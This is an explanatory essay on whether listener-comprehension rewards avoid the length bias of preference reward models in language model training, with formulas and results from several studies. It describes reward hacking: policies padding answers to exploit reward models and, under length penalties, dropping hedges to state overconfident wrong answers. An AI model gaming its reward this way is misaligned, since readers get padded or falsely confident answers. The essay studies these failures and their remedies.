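# Do rewards based on a listener's understanding avoid the length bias of preference reward models?

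## The two kinds of reward and what counts as length bias

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a large body of existing text, then train it further so that its answers suit the people who will read them. Much of this later training uses a reward, a number that represents how good a piece of text is. The reward often comes from a preference reward model, a second network trained to imitate human judgements about which of two answers is better. Training on this reward tends to make answers longer. The reward can also come from a listener, a model that reads the text and tries to recover what the writer meant to convey. Whether rewarding the listener's success keeps answers short is an open question, though it seems safer than rewarding approval because it measures whether the text conveyed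 its message.

### Training a language model on a score

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, samples a response to a prompt. A reward function scores the response, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the score usually covers the complete response, as if the whole text were a single action. A sentence of padding in a good answer can therefore become more probable along with the sentence that answered the question.

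Maximising the score and nothing else is risky. The policy may drift far from the model it started as and exploit weaknesses of the reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn in their statistical survey of the field. Developers therefore subtract a penalty and maximise, on average over prompts x and responses y,

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the model before this stage of training, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A larger β keeps the policy closer to π₀.

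*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the exact solution to this objective, a policy in which each response has a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If a padded answer scores d higher than a plain one with the same content, training to this optimum multiplies the odds of the padded answer against the plain one by exp(d/β). With β at 0.05, a length bonus of only 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 7.4.

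Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced by DeepSeek, is a widely used training method. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The advantage determines how strongly the update favours or discourages that response. If every response in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the prompt provides no training signal, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) aims to address. When rewards differ only slightly, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the differences. GRPO accepts any numerical reward, so a developer can use it with a preference model or a listener.

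### The preference reward model

To build a preference reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which answer they prefer. They then fit a scoring function r to the choices. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts r to make the choices people made as probable as possible. According to Lambert, r is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts the network's internal state at the last token into one number.

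The formula uses only the differences between scores. As Liu and colleagues point out, adding the same amount to every score leaves the fit unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero. The scores also have no natural maximum.

A comparison also records which answer won but not why. In an example Liu and colleagues give from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models, someone asked who the South African president was. The model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4's 33-word answer named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and recommended checking recent sources. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. That choice fits a reward for accuracy, caution or length equally well, and only other comparisons can distinguish between these explanations. If they don't, the policy can learn to raise its score by writing more, a failure that Raheja and Pochhi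 list as "length hacking".

### The listener-recovery reward

A listener-recovery reward involves two models. The speaker is the model under training, the same thing as the policy, and it writes the text. The listener reads only the speaker's text and tries to recover the intended content or to answer questions about it. In general form,

R(u) = S(m, u) − c|u|

where m is the intended content, u is the text, S is the listener's success, |u| is the number of tokens and c is the cost per token. The subtracted term is the utterance cost. It can be zero, and some versions charge for how hard the text is to process instead of for its length. No human judgement of quality enters the formula, but someone has to know m beforehand. A preference model can score an answer to any prompt at all.

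The simplest S comes from games in which the listener picks a referent. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) show a speaker and a listener the same four images. The speaker describes one of them, the listener guesses which, and S is 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. The cost is the number of words. They sample four descriptions of the target, find the shortest one that succeeded, and train the speaker to prefer it to every description that was longer or led to a wrong guess. They chose this over adding S and the cost together because there are many ways to combine the two, and some are hard to optimise. Their method always puts success before brevity, whereas under the summed formula a high enough c would let a short failure beat a long success.

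In a richer variant, the listener answers questions from the text alone. Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, give the speaker a passage to summarise. A frozen listener, one whose parameters stay fixed, then answers a question about the passage with only the summary in view. S is ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap between the listener's answer and the correct one, and the full score is

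(1 − λ) · ROUGE-L − λ · |u|/|p|

where |p| is the length of the passage and λ sets the balance. Dividing by (1 − λ) brings this into the general form, with c = λ/((1 − λ)|p|). For a passage of 150 tokens and λ at 0.1, c is about 0.0007, so a sentence of ten tokens has to raise the overlap by a little over 0.007 to pay for itself. Stöpler and colleagues also tried a cost based on surprisal, the negative log-probability that the listener gives to the text, which charges more for words that are hard to predict. They introduced these costs partly because of an obvious loophole: with c at zero, a speaker could copy out the entire passage and leave the listener lacking nothing.

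The listener can also try to reconstruct the input, for instance by expanding a summary back into the document. S is then the similarity between the reconstruction and the original. This is harder than answering questions because every detail of the input counts, even those no one would ask about.

The last variant sets S to the log-probability that the listener gives to a reference answer. *Computational Language Acquisition with Theory of Mind* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar method, in which the speaker samples several candidate utterances and reranks them using an internal model of the listener, which estimates the probability of the target image given each utterance. Log-probability is a finer measure than accuracy. If a clearer sentence raises the listener's probability for the right answer from 0.80 to 0.95, accuracy doesn't change, because the listener would have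 chosen that answer anyway, but the log-probability rises by about 0.17. The argument that listener rewards resist padding starts from the fact that both measures have a maximum, 1 for accuracy and 0 for log-probability.

### Longer text and padded text

Growth in length alone does not show that a reward is biased. When Vaduguru and colleagues trained a speaker only for success, its messages grew by 7% over a game, but its success also rose, so some of the added words may have helped.

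The training method can also change response length independently of the reward. In the usual form of GRPO, each response's loss is an average over its tokens, so a token in a short response weighs more than a token in a long one. In Lambert's example, two responses of four and seven tokens have equal advantages, and each token receives a gradient of 0.25 in the short response and 0.14 in the long one. When the advantages are negative, this averaging discourages a long failure less per token than a short one. Dividing each response's summed loss by a fixed constant instead of by its length removes the difference. A fair comparison of two rewards therefore has to use the same averaging rule for both.

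Padding is text that a writer could remove without loss to the intended reader. Length bias is a reward's tendency to score longer text higher when the useful content is the same. Both definitions depend on the reader. For example, GPT-4's advice to check recent sources is padding for someone settling a pub quiz but may be useful to someone writing a news report.

There are at least three kinds of padding. Suppose a colleague attends a monthly budget meeting and already knows the room, the chair and the usual length, but needs to learn that the meeting has moved.

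| Version | Message | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The budget meeting has moved from Tuesday to Thursday at 2 pm. | 12 |
| Redundancy | The budget meeting has moved from Tuesday to Thursday at 2 pm. It is no longer on Tuesday; the new time is 2 pm on Thursday. | 26 |
| Keyword stuffing | The budget meeting has moved from Tuesday to Thursday at 2 pm. Budget meeting Thursday 2 pm 14:00 afternoon rescheduled. | 20 |
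| Coverage-driven padding | The budget meeting has moved from Tuesday to Thursday at 2 pm. The room is still 4B, Dana is still in the chair, and the meeting will last an hour as usual. | 32 |

Redundancy means saying the same content more than once. It is padding only if the reader understood it the first time, and repetition might help someone on a bad telephone line. Keyword stuffing adds words that trigger the listener's correct response without forming a useful statement. The colleague learns nothing from the string at the end of the third message, but it gives a weak listener several more chances to guess the right time.

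Coverage-driven padding consists of true but unneeded facts, included in case someone asks the listener about them. Whether it is rewarded depends on what the speaker knows about the questions. If the speaker knows that the only question will be when the meeting takes place, mentioning the room earns no reward. If the speaker doesn't know the question, S becomes an average over all the questions that might be asked, and mentioning the room may earn a little.

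Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, modelled a similar contrast with a guide who advises a mushroom picker. The guide values an utterance by the picker's expected reward at the patch in view, plus (H − 1) times the expected reward at a patch not yet seen, where H is the number of patches to come. In simulations, a guide concerned with a single patch often just said which mushroom to pick. Once H exceeded 2, a guide who could describe features always did so, because a fact such as the value of green mushrooms also applies at other patches. The guide gives only one utterance and there is no penalty for length, so the model supports the claim that hidden questions change what a speaker conveys, but doesn't show how much longer the text becomes.

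### At equal usefulness, which reward pays more?

Suppose two texts, u and u′, are equally useful to the intended reader, but u′ is longer. The extra tokens change a preference model's reward by r(u′) − r(u) and a listener-recovery reward by S(m, u′) − S(m, u) − c(|u′| − |u|). The question is which change is larger.

A held-out listener, meaning a model or person that took no part in training, has to judge whether the texts are equally useful, because the speaker may have adapted to the training listener's quirks. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, trained several speakers with a fixed listener and then tested them with people. Two of the speakers succeeded almost equally often with the fixed listener, at 81% and 80%, but differed by seven points with people, at 75% and 68%.

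The two rewards also come in different units. A difference in r is the log-odds that a person prefers one answer, while S may be a share of correct guesses. GRPO's advantages put them on a common scale, because they don't change when all the rewards in a group are rescaled or shifted by a constant. Suppose the policy generates the four messages about the meeting as one group. A preference model that scores them equally except for a fixed bonus per word gives the plain message an advantage of −1.42 and the longest message, about the room and the chair, +1.28. A listener that recovers the new time from every message gives all four an advantage of zero if there is no utterance cost. With any fixed cost per word, the plain message gets +1.42 and the longest −1.28. The size of that cost doesn't change the advantages as long as nothing else in the reward varies within the group.

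This calculation assumes that the listener perfectly understands all four messages. A real listener may miss a plain statement, respond to a bare keyword or face a question the speaker could not foresee, and in each of those cases the extra words can raise S itself.

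## How preference reward models come to pay for length

A preference reward model can score longer text higher even though its training objective doesn't include length. People choose the longer of two answers slightly more often, so the model learns to use length to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then makes long answers more probable because they score well. Even if length adds only a little to the reward model's accuracy, the learned preference for it can determine the length of everything the policy writes.

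### From a small majority to a strong cue

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) established this. Its models are dated now, with 7 billion parameters and from the first Llama generation, but few later papers examine the process so thoroughly. The study used three preference datasets. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to open questions. Stack pairs answers from technical forums and treats the one with more upvotes as preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies in each dialogue pair, one of them under an instruction to be unhelpful, so no person judged the pairs.

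Singhal and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to each set and used it to train a policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method older than GRPO.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
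| Mean tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

The first two rows show that a rule that always picks the longer answer would be right on 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, while the trained 7-billion-parameter reward model was right on 61.5%, about six points more. The size of the majority for long answers doesn't predict how strongly the model's scores correlate with length. WebGPT has the smallest majority but the highest correlation, measured among eight answers to the same prompt.

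To find the cause of the length bias, Singhal and colleagues tracked each pair's margin during training, which is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. Most margins stayed near zero, which means that the reward model learned little from most of the data. In most pairs with large positive margins, the preferred answer was the longer one. In pairs with large negative margins, where the model was confidently wrong, the preferred answer was usually the shorter one. The model had learned to favor longer answers from a minority of easy pairs, and it also favored them in the hard pairs.

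The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as compression. A reward model has to combine truthfulness, tone, relevance and much else into one number, which best reflects the features that are easy to measure. Extra text is also easier for a policy to produce than better reasoning. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two causal paths to the score, one from features that matter to the reader and one from features such as length. Its remedy divides the reward model's internal state into two parts and uses only one of them to compute the score.

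To reduce length bias, Singhal and colleagues balanced the data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every difference in length. This worked well on Stack, where the correlation between reward and length fell to −0.09. A policy trained on the new reward wrote 148 tokens on average and beat the standard PPO policy in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT the correlation also vanished, but the reward model's accuracy dropped to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, so a reward model can evidently still learn to favour length from balanced data.

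### How training amplifies the cue

Suppose a reward model learned only that WebGPT's annotators chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time, or about five times for every four times they chose the shorter. To reproduce that preference under the Bradley–Terry formula, it would have to score the longer answer about 0.23 higher. Singhal and colleagues set the KL coefficient β at 0.04. With that setting, a lead of 0.23 multiplies the odds of the longer answer by exp(0.23/0.04), or roughly 300, at the optimum of the training objective. A policy that started out equally likely to write either answer would then almost never write the shorter one. Real training need not reach the optimum, and a real length bonus varies from text to text, but training can still amplify a small preference for length because it maximizes an objective instead of matching the proportions of annotators' choices.

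To find out how much of the reward gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after PPO within each bucket. On WebGPT, the gain at equal length was 2% of the total. This figure is uncertain because the answers grew so much during training that few shared a bucket with the originals. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, the lengths stayed closer together and the share was 15%, which is still low. On Stack, the share was 53%, partly because answers were already near the length limit when training began.

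Singhal and colleagues then discarded the reward model and rewarded length alone, with a score that peaked at a target number of tokens. Against the model before reinforcement learning, the length-only policy won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. With the learned reward, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%. The judges were language models, which may well favour length themselves. But taking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave longer text than the length-only policy on WebGPT and RLCD, and won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains the difference, because a policy that must write more while staying close to ordinary text does better to add description than to repeat itself. If so, some of the added length was useful to a reader.

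### Length inflation in 2026 and a remedy

Better reward models have not ended the problem. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (March 2026), Li, Lou and colleagues used GRPO to train two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on prompts from a public chat platform. The reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which is among the best preference models. They tested the trained models on Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval, two benchmarks in which a language model judges answers to user requests.

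| Model and method | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, initial | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR³ | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, initial | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Plain GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto. The smaller model's AlpacaEval answers grew to 2.7 times their original length while its score fell. Li and colleagues propose Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³) as a remedy. With GR³, Qwen3-8B used almost exactly as many tokens as before training and scored higher than under GRPO, so the higher score did not require the thousand tokens that GRPO had added.

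GR³ multiplies the reward R of each response by a factor that shrinks with length:

R · 1 / (1 + α · ℓ/ℓ̄)

Here ℓ is the response's length, ℓ̄ is the mean length in its group, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Li and colleagues tested several strengths and chose α = 0.33. At that value, a response of average length keeps about 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps about 60%, so the longer response needs a reward about 25% higher before the penalty to match the shorter one. Because each response is compared with its own group's mean, long answers are not all treated as excessive when the prompt calls for them.

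Most earlier methods subtract a length penalty from the reward. Shortening a response then raises the reward by the same amount whether the answer is good or bad, so a policy can gain reward by writing very little. Li and colleagues report that subtraction made responses shorten rapidly and performance worsen at every penalty strength they tried. If the reward is instead multiplied by a length-based factor, the gain from brevity depends on quality. Cutting an average-length response in half raises its rescaled reward by about 0.10 if the original reward R is 0.9, but by only 0.01 if R is 0.1.

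They choose α so that the penalty should not push the advantage below zero for a hypothetical response with the group's highest reward and average length, since training would then discourage good answers of normal length. In a short trial run at the start of training, they measure how often each candidate value meets this condition, and they take the largest value that nearly always does.

The method needs rewards that are never negative, because shrinking a score of −2 towards zero would raise it, and a longer answer would then earn more. Li and colleagues avoid this by passing the difference between the response's score and a reference answer's score through a sigmoid, which gives a number between 0 and 1. They introduced the sigmoid to stabilise training, but it also caps the reward, which matters for the comparison with listeners. Answers still doubled in length under GRPO. A cap is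 evidently not enough by itself, at least if the policy is not yet near it or if GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies the small differences that remain.

Given these results, a listener reward should be compared with a preference reward that already has a working length correction, because beating the GRPO run would be easy and would show little.

### Reward models that penalise length

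Not every current reward model errs towards long text. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where a solution can be made longer without becoming more or less correct. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct solution and an incorrect one, averaging 171 and 184 words, then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. The study counted how often each reward model scored the concise correct solution above the incorrect one, and how often it did so for the verbose version. If length had no effect, the two rates would be equal.

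All five models showed a significant gap. An older one, built on the DeBERTa network, was at chance when both solutions had ordinary lengths but usually ranked the correct solution first when it was verbose, so it was rewarding length. Several recent models had the opposite gap and more often ranked concise wrong solutions above wordy correct ones. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overshoot. The problem is that brevity can outweigh correctness, whereas a mild preference for the shorter of two correct solutions would be acceptable.

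The Skywork model that Li and colleagues used was among the five, so it rewarded long chat answers even though it belongs to a recent, carefully curated family. Length bias depends on the text being tested. A longer rewrite of an arithmetic solution adds only words, but a policy answering an open question can add material that looks substantive.

Fein and colleagues also propose a fix. They average the network's internal states for verbose solutions and for concise ones, and treat the difference between the two averages as a direction that represents verbosity. They then remove that direction from the state before the model computes its score. This narrowed the gaps in both directions without lowering accuracy on the concise solutions.

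### When a penalty moves the problem elsewhere

Penalizing length can make a model's answers less accurate. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and the same Skywork reward model, but subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They did four training runs at each of three values of λ: 0, 4 and 8. As λ rose from 0 to 8, the mean response shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a poorer guide to whether its answers were correct. With λ at 0, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the damage.

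Lamparth and colleagues use the term "bias substitution" for what happens when a penalty suppresses one cue and training exploits another that correlates with it. Hedging plausibly links length to confidence, because a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" adds tokens. Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models scored blunt wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Under a length penalty, dropping the hedge from a wrong answer would therefore both reduce the penalty and raise the reward model's score.

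The experiment gives stronger evidence of the harm than of this explanation for it. Stated confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by fifteen, and a small model may make more mistakes simply because it has less room to work towards an answer. The penalty was also severe. At λ = 8, fifty tokens lowered the reward by 4 points, and a 4-point lead corresponds to a 98% preference under the Bradley–Terry formula. The penalty was subtracted from the reward, an approach Li and colleagues found to fail, so GR³ might avoid the damage. But their chat benchmarks could easily miss such damage, because a judge who likes confident answers will not mark down misplaced confidence.

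Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a correction's results on a fixed set of texts don't determine its effect on a policy trained with the corrected reward model. They construct four cases in which the results are identical but the effects differ, from real improvement to outright harm. The cases differ only in the policy's starting point. One published correction cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts taken together. But among answers to the same prompt, which is where a policy's answers compete, the four recent reward models they tested ended up with negative correlations, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. Of 30 published works on correcting preference rewards, Lamparth and colleagues found none that reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather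 than moved elsewhere.

### How much of the preference is legitimate?

People sometimes want a longer answer, and a reward model that ignored this would misrepresent their preferences. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that how much length should count depends on the prompt. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old probably wants more text than someone who asks what makes garlic spicy. Their reward model computes a quality score and a length score, and a third component sets the weight of the length score based on the prompt.

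On WebGPT, the adaptive model agreed with human choices 63.2% of the time, against 62.2% for an ordinary reward model. Two methods that suppress length everywhere did worse. Training on balanced data reached 59.1%, and ODIN, which learns separate quality and length scores and discards the length score, reached 57.9%. Both also fell below the ordinary model in the other four combinations of dataset and base model that Bu and colleagues tried. The adaptive model beat the ordinary one in only one of those four. It did well as a training reward, however. Policies trained on the ordinary reward wrote 261 tokens on average, up from 198 before reinforcement learning. Those trained on the adaptive reward averaged 228 tokens and won 37% of comparisons with the ordinary policies, losing 28% and tying the rest.

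The evidence that annotators wanted the extra length is weaker than it looks from these numbers. Bu and colleagues report separate results for "length-neutral" pairs, in which the shorter answer won, and "length-sensitive" pairs, which are all the others. They made this split without considering what the prompts requested, so a reward model that always favours the longer answer will get every length-neutral pair wrong and almost every length-sensitive pair right. The overall accuracy figures have a related problem, because the test pairs come from the same kind of annotators as the training pairs. A model that ignores length loses whatever accuracy it could have gained from the annotators' habit of choosing longer answers, whether that habit reflects a need for detail or a hasty impression that more text means more effort.

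In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) studied why long answers win. They tested language models acting as judges, not reward models, and used GPT-4 to both write and judge answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. They propose splitting an answer's quality into desirability, which covers matters such as correctness and consistency, and information mass, which they measure as conditional entropy, roughly the amount of content that can't be predicted from the instruction. An answer pasted three times is longer but contains no more information, and it won less than half the time against the single copy. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also lost. The answers GPT-4 wrote when told to be detailed beat its ordinary ones, which beat its concise ones.

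So the judge penalised plain redundancy and rewarded additional information rather than length itself. That is reasonable when the reader can use the information, but often the reader can't. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the instruction was to decide whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 picked an answer hundreds of words long, while people picked the shorter one. Information mass doesn't account for what the reader already knows or needs. By that measure, the budget meeting message that adds the room and the chair contains more information than the plain one, even though the colleague already knew both facts.

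## The case that listener rewards resist padding

Once a listener has understood the intended content, repeating or elaborating on it can't improve that understanding much, so the reward stops rising. A preference model's score can keep rising with length if the annotators it learned from tended to choose longer answers.

### The limit on further reward

Let p be the probability that the listener gives to the intended content m after reading the text u, so that p = L(m|u). The reward before any cost is log p. If the speaker then adds more text and the probability becomes p′, the gain is

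log p′ − log p ≤ −log p

because p′ can't exceed 1 and log 1 is 0. This limit covers all additions together. If the speaker adds ten sentences, their gains sum to the difference between the last log-probability and the first, so whatever one sentence earns is no longer available to the others.

At p = 0.95, the remaining gain is 0.051 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). With a penalty of 0.01 per token, five tokens incur 0.05 and six incur 0.06, so any addition longer than five tokens lowers the total reward.

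| Listener's probability p | Most that further text can earn | Longest addition that can pay, at 0.01 per token | At 0.001 per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 69 tokens | 693 tokens |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 22 | 223 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 5 | 51 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1 | 10 |

Suppose a preference model predicts that an answer with 50 extra tokens beats the same answer without them 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the longer answer's score is higher by log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. If every further 50 tokens adds the same amount, 500 extra tokens raise the score by 2.0, about forty times the most that a listener reward could rise for the same addition at p = 0.95. The formula allows the score to keep rising with length, though a real reward model's slope may flatten or reverse at some point.

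A penalty of 0.01 per token would stop this padding too, since 50 more tokens would add 0.20 to the reward and incur a penalty of 0.5. But if the penalty is below 0.004 per token, padding always raises the net reward under the preference model, so the best length has no limit. Any positive penalty sets a limit under the listener reward, so a much smaller one is enough. A developer using a preference model has to find a penalty larger than the reward added per token, which probably varies from prompt to prompt, and a penalty that high may also deter useful sentences.

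Even without a length penalty, the listener reward encourages little padding. With β at 0.04, as in Singhal and colleagues' experiments, a reward gain of 0.051 multiplies the odds of the longer text by about 3.6 at the training optimum, while a gain of 2.0 multiplies them by more than 10²¹. If the listener is certain of the content after either text, training leaves the odds as they were in the starting model, so it neither adds padding nor removes any that was already there.

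All of this holds only if the listener is nearly certain after reading a plain text. A noisy listener or a hidden question can prevent that certainty.

### Where the cost term comes from

The idea of subtracting a cost from a listener's success comes from the Rational Speech Acts model, which the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012 and reviewed in 2016. They wanted to explain how people choose words and how others read meaning into the choice. The model starts with a literal listener L₀, who knows only what the words mean and divides probability among everything they are true of. The speaker imagines this listener and gives each utterance the utility

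U(u; m) = log L₀(m|u) − cost(u)

The speaker then chooses u with probability proportional to exp(α · U(u; m)), where a larger α makes the best utterance more likely. *From partners to populations* (2021) gives the two terms weights that sum to 1 and assumes that cost increases with utterance length. *An Incremental Iterated Response Model of Pragmatics* (2018) also allows the cost to come from a language model, which makes it higher for unusual wording.

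This utility is the listener-recovery reward in its log-probability form. If the starting model assigns all utterances equal probability, the speaker's choice rule is also the optimum of KL-regularised training, with α = 1/β. The speaker model's predictions therefore also apply to a fully trained policy.

An example from *When redundancy is useful* (2019) has three objects: a big blue one, a big red one and a small blue one. Suppose the speaker means the small blue one, each word carries a penalty of 0.1 and α is 10. The table adds a two-word option to the single words in the original example.

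| Utterance | L₀'s probability for the target | Utility | Chance of being chosen | Chance with no cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 0.5 | −0.79 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| "small" | 1 | −0.1 | 73% | 50% |
| "small blue" | 1 | −0.2 | 27% | 50% |

"Blue" leaves two candidates, so the speaker almost never uses it alone. "Small" identifies the target, so the listener's success is already at its maximum and adding "blue" can't raise it. If words have no cost, the speaker is indifferent between "small" and the longer description. If they do have a cost, the longer description has lower utility, and as α grows the speaker settles on "small", the shortest sufficient utterance.

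*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) extends this to texts of several sentences by adding up the penalties for each sentence. Its listener fully absorbs every sentence, so restating an established fact brings no benefit. In the budget meeting example, the 14 words that repeat the new time would bring no benefit and add 14 times the penalty for one word.

### Grice's maxim of quantity

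Frank and Goodman's model formalises an idea from the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed in 1975 that people in conversation expect each other to follow certain maxims. One of these, the maxim of quantity, is that a contribution should be as informative as the exchange requires, but no more informative than that.

*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) shows the connection by rewriting the speaker's choice as a product of three factors. If all the possible meanings are equally likely beforehand and n(u) is the number of them that u is true of, the chance of choosing u is proportional to

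truth(u, m) · (1/n(u))^α · exp(−α · cost(u))

The first factor is 1 if u is true of m and 0 otherwise, so the speaker never says anything false. The second, informativity, favours utterances that leave few alternatives, and the third favours low-cost utterances. The introduction matches these factors to Grice's maxims of quality, quantity and manner, the last of which includes being brief. The maxim of quantity has two halves: give as much information as is needed, and give no more than that. The informativity factor secures the first half but never penalises surplus information, so the speaker needs the cost factor to respect the second.

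Dale and Reiter, in *The Role of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, reached a similar conclusion about computer programs that describe objects. An early algorithm of Dale's checks whether the description so far fits only one object and stops if it does. Otherwise it adds the property that rules out the most alternatives and checks again. A program that works towards a goal like this meets the first half of the maxim automatically, because it can't finish until it has given enough information. Whether it also meets the second half depends on how strictly one reads it. Nothing in the program's design makes it add unneeded facts, but the programmer has to explicitly enforce a rule against every unnecessary word.

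Strict brevity is also hard to achieve. Reiter showed that finding the shortest distinguishing description is equivalent to minimal set cover, a problem with no known efficient solution in general, and Dale and Reiter believed that people don't do it. The utility function ranks the shortest sufficient text first, but a policy trained by sampling a few responses at a time may never produce that text. A listener reward is therefore more likely to discourage deliberate additions than to find the minimum.

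### Rewarding the likelihood of a reference answer

Several recent training methods use a reward of nearly the same form. A model writes its reasoning about a problem, and the reward is the probability or log-probability that it then assigns to a reference answer. The reasoning corresponds to the utterance, and the reference answer corresponds to m. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) uses the probability of the whole answer. This equals the average reward from sampling an answer and checking whether it matches the reference. *RLPR* (2025) combines the probabilities of the answer's individual tokens.

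*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares these rewards on two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. MATH and DeepScaleR contain math problems with short answers, NuminaProof contains problems that require proofs, and Alpaca contains general instructions with mostly long answers. None of the rewards in the table penalizes length.

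| Mean tokens of reasoning | Before training | Log-probability reward | Probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama | 327 | 299 | 314 |
| MATH, Qwen | 222 | 381 | 429 |
| DeepScaleR, Llama | 355 | 437 | 340 |
| DeepScaleR, Qwen | 218 | 533 | 481 |
| NuminaProof, Llama | 474 | 9 | 470 |
| NuminaProof, Qwen | 226 | 5 | 225 |
| Alpaca, Llama | 134 | 14 | 59 |
| Alpaca, Qwen | 84 | 17 | 17 |

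With the log-probability reward, the reasoning shrank to almost nothing on the tasks with long answers. The token counts include formatting, so a model that wrote no reasoning still registered 5 tokens. On the mathematics problems, the reasoning got shorter early in training and then longer again, and in three of the four cases it ended longer than it began. Success rates rose at the same time. Qwen solved 57% of the MATH problems after training, up from 21%, so much of the added text was probably useful reasoning.

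Supporters of listener rewards can cite the finding that reasoning grew where it helped the model reach the answer and disappeared where it didn't. On NuminaProof, the models that had stopped reasoning predicted the reference proofs as well as models fine-tuned to write the proofs directly. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues penalised short reasoning or held the policy closer to its starting point, the models kept reasoning but performed worse.

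Saturation can't explain the collapse, though. After training, Llama gave the tokens of a reference proof an average log-probability of −1.11, equivalent to a probability of about a third each. The log-probability of a 100-token proof could therefore still rise by 111 nats, enough to offset a penalty of 0.01 per token on 11,100 tokens of reasoning. The gain can approach its limit of −log p only when the listener can become nearly certain of m, as when it picks an image or gives a short answer.

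Kwiatkowski and colleagues say they have no complete explanation. They found that, before training, longer reasoning tended to go with a lower log-probability for the answer, which would push the policy towards brevity from the start. They also suggest that a model writing a long answer can do the necessary reasoning inside its network as it writes. They note that *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025), which treats reasoning as a hidden variable that should make the reference answer more likely, trained for about ten times as long and eventually did better than direct fine-tuning on long answers. Some of the reasoning that their own models dropped might have become useful with more training.

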